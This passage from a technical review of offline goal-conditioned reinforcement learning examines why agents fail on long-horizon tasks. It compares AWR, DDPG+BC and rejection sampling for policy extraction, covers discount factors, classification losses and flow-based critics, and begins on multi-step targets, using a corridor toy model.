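| -0.5 | -0.5 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 90% |

A larger $\alpha$ sharpens the preference whether or not it is correct. At $\alpha = 10$, the policy with exact values goes right 99.9% of the time, and the one with reversed advantages does so only 7% of the time. In the last row, an error shared by both neighbours doesn't change the preference, but it cuts both weights to 22% of their correct size. Since one network fits all states, this state then has less influence on the fit.

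Ahn and colleagues blame reversed advantages for many of HIQL's failures on distant goals.

AWR can also fail to make use of a correct value function. Park and colleagues give three reasons in their 2024 comparison of extraction methods. One is that AWR's weights are always positive, so it never pushes the policy away from a bad action. This does no harm in the corridor, because the two steps compete for probability at the same position. But a robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so each recorded state comes with a single action. A flexible enough network can fit that action whatever its weight, and the policy then just imitates the data.

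Another reason is that a few transitions can dominate training. A transition with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of $e^2$, so the policy effectively learns from a small part of the dataset. With 100,000 transitions from an ant maze, AWR overfitted severely at $\alpha = 3$. Finally, AWR can't go beyond the recorded actions.

### DDPG+BC and the slope of Q

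Suppose that the corridor agent can move any distance between $-1$ and $1$ in a step, and that its recorded moves average zero. With a Gaussian policy of fixed unit variance, DDPG+BC looks for the mean action $\mu$ that maximizes $Q(s,\mu,g) - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}(\mu - a)^2$, averaged over the recorded actions $a$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mu = \bar a + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(s,\mu,g),$$

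where $\bar a$ is the average recorded action. The policy therefore moves away from imitation by the slope of $Q$ divided by the strength of the cloning penalty. At the start of the corridor the slope is about 0.37, so with $\alpha = 1$ the agent moves right at about a third of its top speed. With $\alpha = 0.3$ it moves at full speed.

Adding 100 to every value doesn't change the slope, but a small ripple can reverse it. If the learned $Q$ has a sine-wave error with amplitude 0.05 and a period of 0.2 units of action, the slope of the error reaches $0.05 \times 2\pi/0.2 = 1.57$, four times the true slope. Gradient ascent can then stop at a local maximum to the left of zero. The values of a full step left and a full step right still differ by about 0.74, and the ripple changes each by at most 0.05, so a method that compared those two actions would choose correctly.

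### Rejection sampling and the ranking of actions

Rejection sampling makes this kind of comparison, so the size of the action gap doesn't matter if the values are exact. It also avoids training the policy on the values, which saves a lot of computation when the policy needs many network passes to produce an action. *Expressive Value Learning for Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses rejection sampling for this reason, but acknowledges that it may not be the most effective extraction method.

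Sampling more actions helps only if $Q$ ranks them reliably, because one badly overrated proposal is enough to mislead the agent. Suppose that 1% of the imitation policy's proposals are bad actions that $Q$ rates above all the good ones. An agent that samples one action takes a bad one 1% of the time. If it samples 32 and takes the one $Q$ rates highest, it takes a bad one 27.5% of the time, and with 256 samples the figure is 92%.

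*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a control that picks an action at random from the same set of proposals, to show how much of the agent's performance comes from ranking them.

They also compared rejection sampling's fixed proposals with policies that train on the values. They marked out the region containing about 95% of an imitation policy's actions, then measured the share of actions that fell outside it after training from the same starting point. The share was 6.8% for pure imitation, 16.8% for a method that maximizes $Q$ with a cloning penalty, and 31.3% for weighted regression. The learned values were higher for actions outside the region, so the policies had moved towards actions with high estimates. The dataset contains little evidence about these actions, so overestimates of their value are likely to go uncorrected,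 although a rare action can still be the best one.

### When the policy falls back on imitation

With heavy discounting, all three methods lose their preference for the better action as the goal gets farther away. The next table uses $\gamma = 0.99$. The columns for AWR ($\alpha = 3$) and DDPG+BC ($\alpha = 1$) assume exact values. For rejection sampling, the agent chooses between a step left and a step right, and the error in the difference between their estimated values has a spread of 0.89, as in the earlier example.

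| Steps to the goal | AWR: weight of right relative to left | DDPG+BC: average move | Rejection sampling: wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 234 | 0.91 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 0.37 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1.0003 | 0.00004 | 50% |

At 1,000 steps, the AWR and DDPG+BC policies do what the recorded agent did on average, even though every value is correct. Rejection sampling chooses at random from the imitation policy's proposals, so on average it also does what the recorded agent did.

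No single $\alpha$ can fix this at every distance. AWR would need an $\alpha$ of about 25,000 to restore a nine-to-one preference at 1,000 steps. Ten steps from the goal, the same $\alpha$ would give a step to the right a weight of about $e^{23{,}000}$, far too large to store as a floating-point number. DDPG+BC has the same problem, and dividing $Q$ by its average magnitude in a batch doesn't remove it, because that divides the near and far slopes by the same number.

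Methods that lower the values of unrecorded actions may also flatten the values. When Lin and colleagues tested such a penalty in a two-cube task, success peaked at a coefficient of 10 and fell at higher coefficients. They attribute the drop to the penalty shrinking the differences in value between all actions, good and bad.

### The 2024 study of bottlenecks

Researchers had mostly blamed the value function for poor results in offline RL. Park and colleagues tested that view in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, considering three possible bottlenecks: errors in the values, poor policy extraction, and poor generalization of the policy to states it reaches when it runs.

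*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* separates value learning from policy extraction by using only methods that train the value function without involving the policy. The values and the policy can then be trained on different amounts of data. In eight simulated environments, the experiments covered every combination of the two amounts with different value learners and three policy extraction methods (AWR, DDPG+BC and rejection sampling), 15,488 runs in all. If extra policy data improves performance and extra value data doesn't, the policy is the bottleneck.

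The extraction method often mattered more than the value learner. On a simulated walking robot with exploratory data, the same IQL values led to scores of 99 with AWR, 140 with rejection sampling and 191 with DDPG+BC. Replacing IQL with SARSA, which learns the value of the recorded behaviour instead of the optimal value, raised the DDPG+BC score by only 2 points.

In a goal-reaching ant maze, policy data limited AWR whatever the value of $\alpha$. Policy data also limited DDPG+BC when the cloning penalty was strong, but value data limited it when the penalty was weak. An intermediate penalty did well across the whole grid.

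The exception was the environment most like the corridor, an ant maze with one fixed goal, a sparse reward and long trajectories. Policies extracted from IQL's values scored 12 with AWR, 17 with DDPG+BC and 24 with rejection sampling. Policies extracted from SARSA's values scored 0 with all three methods, so none of them could make up for the wrong values.

To study generalization, Park and colleagues trained policies offline on six tasks and then let them continue learning by acting. Throughout, they measured how far the policy's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: the training states, held-out states from the same dataset, and the states the policy visited. In many environments, only the distance in the visited states fell, and it was the best predictor of performance. They concluded that offline policies were often already about as good as they could get in states like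 the recorded ones, and failed because they ended up in unfamiliar ones. They acknowledge that distance from an expert's action is an imperfect measure, because very different actions can be equally good.

Moving the policy's action a little at each step in the direction that increased the frozen $Q$ also outperformed the original IQL policy on many tasks, without any retraining. The value function must therefore have contained useful information that the policy had not learned to use.

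### What later results change

Park and colleagues advised practitioners always to use DDPG+BC, but Lin and colleagues found a case for rejection sampling. They trained an imitation policy, froze it, and used a separately trained value function only to choose among the policy's proposed actions. With IQL's values, this raised average success over 30 goal-reaching tasks from 47.89% to 68.49%. IQL never uses the policy's actions to train its values, so the gain must come from the extraction step.

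The disagreement may come from the policy that proposes the actions. The 2024 study sampled its proposals from a Gaussian, which has a single peak and so represents several distinct good actions poorly. Lin and colleagues used a flow-matching policy, which can represent them. Their tasks did not include the giant mazes, so their results don't show how well rejection sampling works over the longest distances.

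The 2024 study also didn't settle what happens on much longer tasks. In *Horizon Reduction*, the 2025 study that introduced the combination lock, Park and colleagues tried to remove the earlier bottlenecks by using policies that can represent complex action distributions, datasets 100 times as large, and test goals that didn't require the agent to generalize beyond the data. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at stacking eight cubes. Replacing one-step targets with multi-step targets, with networks of the same size, improved results on many of the tasks, which suggests that the value function was limiting performance.

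The 2025 results also show a policy problem that gets worse with distance to the goal. Even with perfect values, a flat policy has to learn the right action for every combination of state and distant goal, and in a maze that action depends on the whole layout. Without using a value function, imitation that first predicted a nearby subgoal did much better than flat imitation on some tasks. Flat imitation never succeeded on the eight-cube task.

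The best extraction method can also depend on what the policy chooses. For a policy that chooses subgoals, Park and colleagues found that rejection sampling worked better than methods that follow the slope of $Q$, especially on the puzzles. A puzzle subgoal includes buttons that are either on or off, and the slope of $Q$ between those two states has no clear meaning.

These studies suggest several possible causes for the same failure. A practitioner can test for each by changing one part of the system and keeping the others fixed.

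### Giving the agent correct subgoals

HIQL suits this kind of test because it has two separate policies, an upper one that picks a subgoal and a lower one that picks the actions to reach it. HIQL extracts both from the same value function with AWR. Ahn and colleagues kept the trained lower policy and replaced the upper one with an oracle that always chose the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest path to the goal. In many of the eight difficult mazes they tried, HIQL on its own succeeded less than 20% of the time. With the oracle, it succeeded about 90% of the time.

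The lower policy can therefore control the robot, and the values for nearby goals are good enough to train it. The failure must come from choosing subgoals for a distant goal, either because the long-range values are wrong or because the upper policy learns badly from them.

Ahn and colleagues blame the value estimates, arguing that AWR cannot be at fault because it trains the lower policy successfully. This is not conclusive, because learning with AWR is harder at long range, where the true differences in value are smaller.

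Their other results are stronger evidence. When they changed how the upper policy's value function was trained and still extracted the policy with AWR, success rose from 4% to 75% in the large ant maze with exploratory data, and from 3% to 79% in the giant humanoid maze with short recorded trips. They tuned some settings separately for each task, but that is unlikely to account for such large gains. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the corridor model, in which choosing subgoals reduces the effect of value noise but doesn't remove it.

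The oracle needs a map of the maze. Without one, a practitioner can take a recorded trajectory that reached the goal and use a state a little further along it as the agent's next subgoal. The same test works for a flat policy, which receives the subgoal in place of the final goal. If the flat policy still fails, long-range value error can't be the only problem.

### When distant training goals weaken the policy

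Zhou and colleagues found that flat policies often fail this test, and their explanation doesn't depend on wrong values. Hindsight relabelling trains a policy on goals at many distances, and they argue that training on distant goals can make the policy worse at reaching near ones.

Standard benchmarks can't test this, because longer tasks normally have more distant goals in both training and use. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested every policy on the same tasks, with optimal subgoals at a fixed distance, and varied only the training goals. They increased the goals' average or maximum distance ahead in the trajectory, or replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the goals with random states from the dataset.

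Imitation policies got much worse at reaching the nearby subgoals as the training goals became more distant. Policies trained with reinforcement learning were less affected, though the size of the effect depended on the extraction method and the type of policy network. Random goals made all the methods worse. But policies could still perform well when trained on some distant goals along with many near ones, so distance alone doesn't explain the results.

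Their explanation is that a distant goal contains little information about the next action. That information is one of the two terms in their bound on how much a value-weighted policy $\pi^*$ can differ from a goal-blind imitation policy $\pi^\beta(a \mid s)$. With $\alpha$ as in AWR, the full bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid S,G),\, \pi^\beta(\cdot \mid S)\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{\alpha^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_Q(S,G)^2\right] + I(A;G \mid S).$$

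$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. In the corridor, it equals the difference between the two policies' probabilities of going right. $\Delta_Q$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the recorded actions. $I(A;G \mid S)$ is the mutual information between action and goal, or how much knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the recorded action in a given state.

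The proof uses a third policy that imitates the recorded actions for each goal but ignores the values. The first term bounds how far weighting by value can move this policy. The average KL divergence between the goal-conditioned imitation policy and the goal-blind one is, by definition, the mutual information. The proof combines the two using the triangle inequality and Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation in terms of KL divergence.

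Suppose the recorded agent in the corridor moved at random. A goal $k$ steps later then gives about $1/(2k)$ nats of information about the first step, which is 0.05 for 10 steps and 0.0005 for 1,000. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value term for a goal 1,000 steps away is practically zero, so the bound is 0.0005. The policy's probability of going right therefore typically differs from the goal-blind policy's by no more than about two percentage points.

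At $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\alpha = 3$, the value term is 0.61, which easily allows a useful policy, although imitation is as weak as before. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning is affected less than imitation.

The information term never grows with distance. Let $I_k$ be the information that the state $k$ steps later provides about the first action. If the recorded agent had no memory, the first action affects the state at a later step $k' > k$ only through the state at step $k$. The chain rule for mutual information then gives $I_k = I_{k'} + J$, where $J$ is the information that the state at step $k$ still provides about the first action once the state at step $k'$ is known. $J$ is never negative, and it is positive when paths that began with different actions merge. After one step in the corridor, for example, the agent's position shows which way it went. After two steps it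 may be back where it began, having gone right and then left or left and then right, and its position no longer shows which way it went first.

The theorem averages over all the training goals, so it doesn't explain why a policy should get worse at nearby ones. With enough data and capacity, a network could follow near goals closely and ignore distant ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a real network, trained mostly on uninformative goals, learns to rely less on any goal. To test this, they measured how much small changes in the goal and the state affected the policy's action. As the training goals became more distant, the policies became relatively less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state, even when the goal was close. Random training goals had the same effect.

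Zhou and colleagues point out that this measure covers only small changes in the input and is not an estimate of mutual information. The main comparison also averages only three training runs per setting, on four manipulation environments. But they tried to reverse the effect by training a policy to respond to the state the way a short-range policy does, a method they call Sobolev bootstrapping. Success improved on most tasks, which makes a causal link more likely.

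Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with the oracle test on HIQL, because HIQL's lower policy trains only on nearby subgoals and so avoids the problem with distant training goals. A flat policy can suffer from both this problem and a flawed value function, and then neither its values nor the recorded actions indicate which way to go.

To tell the two problems apart, a practitioner can train a second policy from the same values, using only nearby goals, and then give both policies the same correct subgoals. If the second policy does much better, the first policy's training goals are the problem. If both do well, the long-range values are the most likely cause.

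### When the policy cannot see what the values can

Some methods, including HIQL, compress the goal into a short code trained only to predict values. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) shows that such a code can discard information the policy needs, which is another way for a policy to fail despite accurate values.

In the corridor, suppose a network computes the code from the state and the goal together, and the code contains only the distance between them. That is enough to predict every value perfectly. But goals 100 steps to the left and 100 steps to the right have the same code, so a policy that receives only the code can't tell which way to go. Training the policy on the uncompressed goal, with the same value function, would reveal that the code is the problem.

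### Choosing the test

A symptom can have more than one cause, so the table gives the most likely cause and a test that could rule it out.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misses distant goals but succeeds with correct nearby subgoals | Wrong long-range values | Retrain only the values, for example with multi-step targets, and extract the policy in the same way |
| The agent fails even with correct nearby subgoals | Too many distant or random goals in the policy's training | Train a second policy on nearby goals only and give it the same subgoals |
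| A policy trained on nearby goals also fails | Poor motor control or missing data | Check whether the dataset contains the movements that the agent needs |
| The policy behaves like an imitation policy | Value differences too small for the chosen $\alpha$ | Vary $\alpha$, then try rejection sampling with the same $Q$ |
| Values rise steadily along good routes, but success is low | Poor policy extraction | Compare AWR, DDPG+BC and rejection sampling on the same values |
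| Sampling more actions makes rejection sampling worse | Overrated actions among the proposals | Reduce the number of samples and compare with a random choice from the same proposals |
| Actions are accurate on held-out data, but the agent fails when it runs | Poor generalization to unfamiliar states | Compare the action error in held-out states with the error in states that the agent visits |
| The action barely changes when the goal does | A policy that ignores its goal | Measure the policy's sensitivity to nearby goals, then retrain with fewer distant and random ones |
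| Values are accurate, but the policy receives a compressed goal | Loss of information in the goal's code | Retrain the policy with the full goal |

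## What data, network size and the discount factor can repair

If the tests suggest that the value function is at fault, a practitioner can first try more data, a larger network, better tuning or a different discount factor. These repairs keep one-step targets, so they don't shorten the chain of updates. By the error recursion, they can help only by reducing the error in each update or by strengthening the signal that the policy uses.

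### A thousand times more data

In *Horizon Reduction*, Park and colleagues generated up to a billion transitions for each of four tasks: stacking eight cubes, the button puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and the giant humanoid maze. They trained four standard methods for 5 million updates each: imitation with a flow-matching policy, IQL, contrastive reinforcement learning and SAC+BC (soft actor-critic with behaviour cloning). Imitation and contrastive reinforcement learning don't bootstrap. SAC+BC learns $Q$ from one-step targets that use the current policy's actions, and extracts the policy much as DDPG+BC does, with a bonus for randomness.

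The table gives success rates in percent with 1 million and then 100 million transitions.

| Task | Imitation | IQL | Contrastive | SAC+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 0 → 0 | 8 → 20 | 0 → 15 | 17 → 19 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 0 → 0 | 0 → 13 | 0 → 2 | 9 → 14 |
| Giant humanoid maze | 1 → 6 | 1 → 17 | 40 → 76 | 3 → 36 |

Increasing the data from 100 million to a billion transitions changed little, except that contrastive learning gained 10 points on the larger puzzle. On the smaller puzzle, IQL, contrastive learning and SAC+BC finished with average success rates of 19%, 19% and 16% across five test goals. With a billion transitions, IQL reached one of these goals 97% of the time and the other four never, and the other two methods show the same pattern. IQL had already reached that one goal 99% of the time with 10 million transitions,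 so a hundredfold increase in data did not help it.

SAC+BC with multi-step targets reached 71% on the smaller puzzle with the same billion transitions and the same networks, so the puzzle data were not the problem. Park and colleagues also ran the standard methods on two cubes and on a 16-button puzzle, using data from the same scripts, and performance generally improved with more data. That check rules out a broken implementation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because eight cubes also have far more possible arrangements than two.

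More data reduces only the sampling error in an update. In a nearly deterministic simulator this error is already small, and the other sources of error remain. The training budget also matters, because 5 million updates with batches of 1,024 sample each of a billion transitions only about five times.

Contrastive learning's lead in the humanoid maze is consistent with bootstrapping being the problem, which is how Park and colleagues interpret it. The method's score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 39 points at 100 million transitions. It also failed on the cubes and on most puzzle goals, and those failures must have a cause other than accumulated bootstrapping error. One possible cause is that contrastive learning estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, which on these tasks is random play. Another is the difficulty of fitting a flat policy to distant goals.

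### Larger networks and more tuning

Park and colleagues then tried to rescue SAC+BC on the billion-transition datasets without changing its targets:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger plain and residual networks, up to 591 million parameters | Some gain on some tasks, then a plateau or a decline |
| Transformers with 3 and 41 million parameters | Some gain on some tasks |
| A flow policy in place of a Gaussian one | No gain |
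| Ten $Q$ networks instead of two | Nearly identical results |
| Weight decay | Helped in the humanoid maze only |
| Lower learning rates | No substantial gain |
| Slower target-network updates | No substantial gain |
| Larger batches | Helped in the humanoid maze only |
| 25 million updates instead of 5 million | Helped in the humanoid maze only |

They also tried Bellman residual minimization and could not get it to work at all, which fits its poor performance in tests by Fujimoto and colleagues.

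The three changes that helped in the humanoid maze are ordinary improvements in optimization, so part of the failure there was probably unfinished or unstable training. They are worth trying on maze-like tasks before more elaborate methods. None of the changes in the table made a real difference on the puzzles or the cubes.

On the combination lock, the same kinds of tuning helped one-step DQN little or not at all. Insufficient network capacity was not a plausible explanation there, because the longest lock has 8,192 state-action pairs and the default network has over half a million parameters.

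Park and colleagues conclude that error accumulation may be a fundamental obstacle for one-step TD learning, but they can't rule out that a much larger network with a very low learning rate would converge to the optimal policy. Their largest network on the robot tasks already took eight days to train, and they say that a method scales poorly if it needs an impractical amount of compute.

A table with 8,192 entries would learn the lock exactly from one-step targets, given enough updates for information to travel back from the goal, because a table can fit each target without disturbing the others. The obstacle is therefore a long chain combined with a network that leaves some error at each link. A better fitting method could in principle remove this obstacle, though the usual settings evidently don't.

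### What the discount factor trades

Changing the discount factor costs nothing, and it acts on the signal and the error at once. These are the figures for the start of the corridor, with a reward of $-1$ per step:

| Discount factor | Action gap | Value error from a constant bias $\epsilon$ | Value error from independent noise $\sigma$ | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00009 | $100\,\epsilon$ | $7\,\sigma$ | -100 |
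| 0.995 | 0.013 | $199\,\epsilon$ | $10\,\sigma$ | -200 |
| 0.999 | 0.74 | $632\,\epsilon$ | $21\,\sigma$ | -1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 1.81 | $952\,\epsilon$ | $30\,\sigma$ | -10,000 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the gap by about 8,500 and the error from a constant bias by only 6. On these figures a higher discount factor always looks worthwhile, but they assume that the error in each update stays the same size, which may not be true with a network.

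One reason is the range of values. If the dataset pairs some states with goals that they can't reach, the network has to output values all the way down to $-1/(1-\gamma)$. If its errors grow in proportion to this range, the gap has to be judged relative to the range. For a goal $T$ steps away, the ratio of gap to range is $\gamma^{T-1}(1+\gamma)(1-\gamma)$. This is largest when $\gamma^2 = (T-1)/(T+1)$, which gives $\gamma \approx 0.999$ for $T = 1{,}000$. Thrun and Schwartz's limit on overestimation peaks at almost the same discount factor. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.999 to 0.9999 makes the gap 2.5 times as large but the range ten times as large.

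The other reason is stability. A lower discount factor can stop the exponential growth in error that occurs when the network extrapolates and $\gamma\kappa$ exceeds 1. In the earlier example with $\kappa = 1.01$, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.999 to 0.99 reduces $\gamma\kappa$ to 0.9999 and cuts the total error at the start from about $860{,}000\,\epsilon$ to $952\,\epsilon$.

A low discount factor can also act as a regularizer, which reduces overfitting. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent planning with a model estimated from little data can do better with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate it, because fewer policies can then look optimal by accident. Hu and colleagues described a similar effect in offline reinforcement learning in 2022. This helps when an agent with a shorter horizon would still find the reward. In the corridor, lowering the discount factor to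 0.99 makes the discounted value of the reward almost zero at the start.

### The test with a higher discount factor

Ahn and colleagues checked whether a higher discount factor alone could repair HIQL. Their own repair trains the value function on jumps of $n$ recorded steps, with one penalty and one discount per jump, so that the optimal value becomes

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^{d/n}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Ordinary one-step training with the discount factor $\gamma^{1/n}$ has the optimal value

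$$-\frac{1-\gamma^{d/n}}{1-\gamma^{1/n}}.$$

The numerators are identical, so the two functions differ only by a constant factor of about $n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 20$, the one-step discount factor is 0.9995. Both versions have to learn the same shape, but the one-step version does so through a chain $n$ times as long.

They used $n = 15$ for the ant and 20 for the humanoid. The first number in each cell is the success rate in percent, and the second is the order-consistency ratio.

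| Task | HIQL | HIQL with $\gamma^{1/n}$ | Training on jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, exploratory data | 4, 0.75 | 3, 0.76 | 75, 0.97 |
| Ant, giant maze, short trips | 2, 0.91 | 0, 0.79 | 37, 0.94 |
| Humanoid, large maze, short trips | 28, 0.76 | 22, 0.75 | 57, 0.89 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short trips | 3, 0.71 | 2, 0.72 | 79, 0.94 |

(The HIQL success rates for the humanoid again come from the full results. Measured against the 12% in the summary table, the higher discount factor would appear to help in the large humanoid maze.)

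The higher discount factor didn't raise success on any of the four tasks, and in the giant ant maze it made the order of the values clearly worse. The comparison of success rates is flawed because advantage-weighted regression responds to the scale of the values, so a fair comparison needs a separate $\alpha$ for each version. But the order-consistency ratio doesn't depend on scale, and it shows the same failure. This result is the best single piece of evidence that a stronger signal is not enough when the chain of updates stays the same length.

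### Uneven action gaps and logarithmic values

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) investigated why low discount factors fail in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*. They used linear function approximation on a chain of 50 states with a reward at each end. Each feature covered one, two, three or five neighbouring states, and the features could represent any value function exactly. With one state per feature, learning worked at every discount factor. With wider features, learning collapsed below a threshold discount factor, and this threshold rose with feature width.

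Van Seijen and colleagues propose that the action gaps had become too uneven across states. Squared-error training tends to produce errors of similar size everywhere, but how large an error can be before it changes the chosen action depends on the gap in that state. They also tested whether the gaps were simply too small. Multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times as large, changed nothing. Adding 100 to every value, which makes the gaps smaller relative to the values, also had no effect.

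The first of these results is not very surprising, because with linear features and values that start at zero, multiplying the rewards by 100 multiplies every learned value by 100, including the errors. The experiment therefore shows that the absolute size of a gap doesn't matter, but leaves open whether its size relative to the error does. The unevenness explanation is compatible with a signal-to-noise ratio that varies from state to state.

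They measure unevenness by the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of the gap. For the corridor, the value is about 0.13 at $\gamma = 0.999$ and 1.26 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The remedy is to store the values on a logarithmic scale:

$$f(x) = c\,\ln(x + \gamma^k) + d.$$

Each update converts the stored estimate back to an ordinary value, computes the usual target, and converts the result to the logarithmic scale. The constant $k$ sets how many steps away a reward can be before its value becomes too small to represent. When outcomes are random, averaging their logarithms underestimates their mean, so the full method first averages on the ordinary scale with a small step size. It also keeps separate estimates for positive and negative rewards.

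With a reward of 1 on arrival, the corridor shows what this does. The optimal value is $\gamma^T$, and its logarithm is $T \ln\gamma$. If $k$ is well above 1,000, the network in effect learns the number of steps to the goal, and the gap between neighbours is $2|\ln\gamma|$ at every distance. The price shows up in the error recursion. On the logarithmic scale the target is $\ln\gamma$ plus the next state's estimate, so

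$$e_t = \epsilon_t + e_{t+1},$$

and discounting no longer shrinks old errors. A logarithmic scale gives the agent the even gaps of undiscounted learning, along with its full accumulation of error.

On the 50-state chain, the method worked at every discount factor tested. Van Seijen and colleagues tuned the discount factor on six Atari games and found that 0.96 worked best for their version of DQN, compared with 0.99 for the original. They set $k$ to 100 for Atari, so those results concern rewards within roughly 100 decisions and are weak evidence about a goal 1,000 steps away.

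### Classification losses

A related idea is to change the loss from regression to classification. Value learning usually penalizes the squared distance between the estimate and the target, but Farebrother and colleagues argued in 2024 for predicting a distribution over bins instead. HL-Gauss, the method they used, divides the range of possible values into bins, spreads each target over nearby bins as a bell curve, and trains the network to predict the probability of each bin. The estimated value is the average of the bin values, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

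Sparse goal-reaching allows a simpler version. With a reward of 1 on arrival, every value lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as a probability. The binary cross-entropy loss for a prediction $x$ and a target $y$ is

$$-y\log x - (1-y)\log(1-x).$$

A small error $\delta$ from the target value $y$ adds about $\delta^2 / \big(2y(1-y)\big)$ to the loss. The same error therefore adds about 250 times as much loss at $y = 0.001$ as at $y = 0.5$, so training gives more weight to errors at distant states, whose values are low.

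The network outputs the logit, $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, which is close to $\log x$ when $x$ is small. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap between the corridor's neighbours shrinks by a factor of about 20,000, from 0.018 at 10 steps to 0.0000009 at 1,000 steps. In logits it shrinks by a factor of only about 10, from 0.21 to 0.02. Park and colleagues also use logits in the policy's objective, and found this crucial on long tasks because the same cloning penalty $\alpha$ can then work for both near and distant goals.

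They found that binary cross-entropy generally worked better than regression, whatever the algorithm. But SAC+BC already used it in the data-scaling study and still stalled at one puzzle goal in five. An early trial of HL-Gauss gave no significant improvement. Binary cross-entropy is worth adopting on long-horizon tasks, but it isn't enough to solve them.

### Ensembles and flow-based critics

Another option is to use more computation for each value estimate. Averaging an ensemble of eight $Q$ networks cuts independent noise to about a third, but it does not reduce a bias they share, which does more damage along a 1,000-step chain. Some methods instead take the minimum of two networks to counter overestimation. If the two errors are independent and normal with spread $\sigma$, the minimum is too low by $0.56\,\sigma$ on average, and at $\gamma = 0.999$ this adds up to about $356\,\sigma$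 at the corridor's start. All positions share this bias, so the ranking of actions can stay the same.

Flow-based critics ("critic" is another name for a learned $Q$) have produced better results. *floq* (Agrawalla, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) computes a value in several small steps. It draws a random number $z$ from a wide interval and moves it $K$ times, each time by $1/K$ of the velocity that a network predicts from the current number, the time $t$, the state and the action. The final number is the estimate of $Q$. In training, it computes an ordinary one-step TD target $y$, picks a random point $(1-t)z + ty$ on the line from $z$ to $y$, and trains the network to output $y - z$ there.

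This training teaches the network to correct errors from earlier steps. At any point $x$ on such a line, $y - z$ equals $(y-x)/(1-t)$, so a perfectly trained network always points from the current number to the target. The final step, at $t = 1 - 1/K$, covers the whole remaining distance, so only that step's own error remains, divided by $K$. Real networks satisfy this condition only partly. Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026) prove in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* that under a weaker version of the condition, the final error still shrinks as a power of $K$.

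The 2025 experiments compared the flow critic with an ordinary one on 50 single-goal OGBench tasks, using the same kind of flow policy:

| Environments | Ordinary critic | Flow critic, one setting for all | Flow critic, tuned per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| The five hardest | 21 | 34 | 38 |
| Large humanoid maze | 16 | 28 | 28 |
| Giant ant maze | 27 | 36 | 51 |

An ensemble of eight ordinary critics, which needs as much computation as eight flow steps, did better than a single critic but worse than the flow critic. The best of many residual networks also did worse than the flow critic in the two mazes. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the number of steps as a new way to scale a critic, alongside width and ensemble size. But more steps are not always better, and in the giant ant maze 8 and 16 steps did worse than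 4.

The 2026 follow-up examined why flow critics succeed. A version trained to model the whole distribution of returns, which some researchers had credited for the success, was no better on two of four tasks and worse on the others, with 30% success against 52% in the large humanoid maze. When Agrawalla and colleagues added zero-mean noise to the training targets, the flow critic lost less performance than an ordinary one. When they froze all but the last two layers midway through training, the ordinary critic collapsed and the flow critic kept improving. Evidence that the flow critic corrects its own errors during the calculation was mixed. Using an outdated network for the first quarter of the steps did no harm on two tasks, but cut success from 98% to 43% in the medium humanoid maze.

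Self-correction moves the estimate closer to the target $y$ within the calculation of one value, but $y$ still contains any error in the next state's value. A flow critic therefore reduces $\epsilon_t$ without changing how errors accumulate through the recursion. If it halved a constant bias, the error at the corridor's start would fall from $632\,\epsilon$ to $316\,\epsilon$, compared with $13\,\epsilon$ for 50-step targets under the same simple assumptions.

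These gains, and the large gain that Sakib and colleagues got from richer position inputs, are evidence against the strongest reading of Park and colleagues' results, that no change to the network can do much for one-step learning on long tasks. But Park and colleagues chose tasks on which standard methods had scored close to zero, while Agrawalla and colleagues' cube tasks have at most two cubes and their largest humanoid maze is one size smaller than Park and colleagues'. We also can't tell from success rates whether a flow critic accumulates less error with distance or is more accurate everywhere. Plotting its value error along the combination lock would distinguish these two explanations.

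## Shortening the chain of updates with multi-step targets

An $n$-step target shortens the corridor's chain of bootstrapped updates from 1,000 to $1{,}000/n$, which reduces the accumulated error. But the $n$ rewards it adds up come from the recorded agent's actions, whether or not those actions were good.

### What one bad recorded action costs

Put the corridor agent 10 steps from the goal, with no discounting and exact value estimates everywhere. Going right is worth $-10$ and going left is worth $-12$. One-step targets give exactly these numbers. Now suppose that the dataset contains three segments from this position, and compute the 3-step target for the first action of each:

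| Recorded steps | Steps left afterwards | 3-step target | True value of the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, left, right | 9 | -12 | -10 |
| right, left, left | 11 | -14 | -10 |
| left, right, right | 9 | -12 | -12 |

Each wrong step later in the segment lowers the target by 2, even though an agent that had learned to go right would never take it. One wrong step makes the good first action look no better than the bad one, and two make it look worse.

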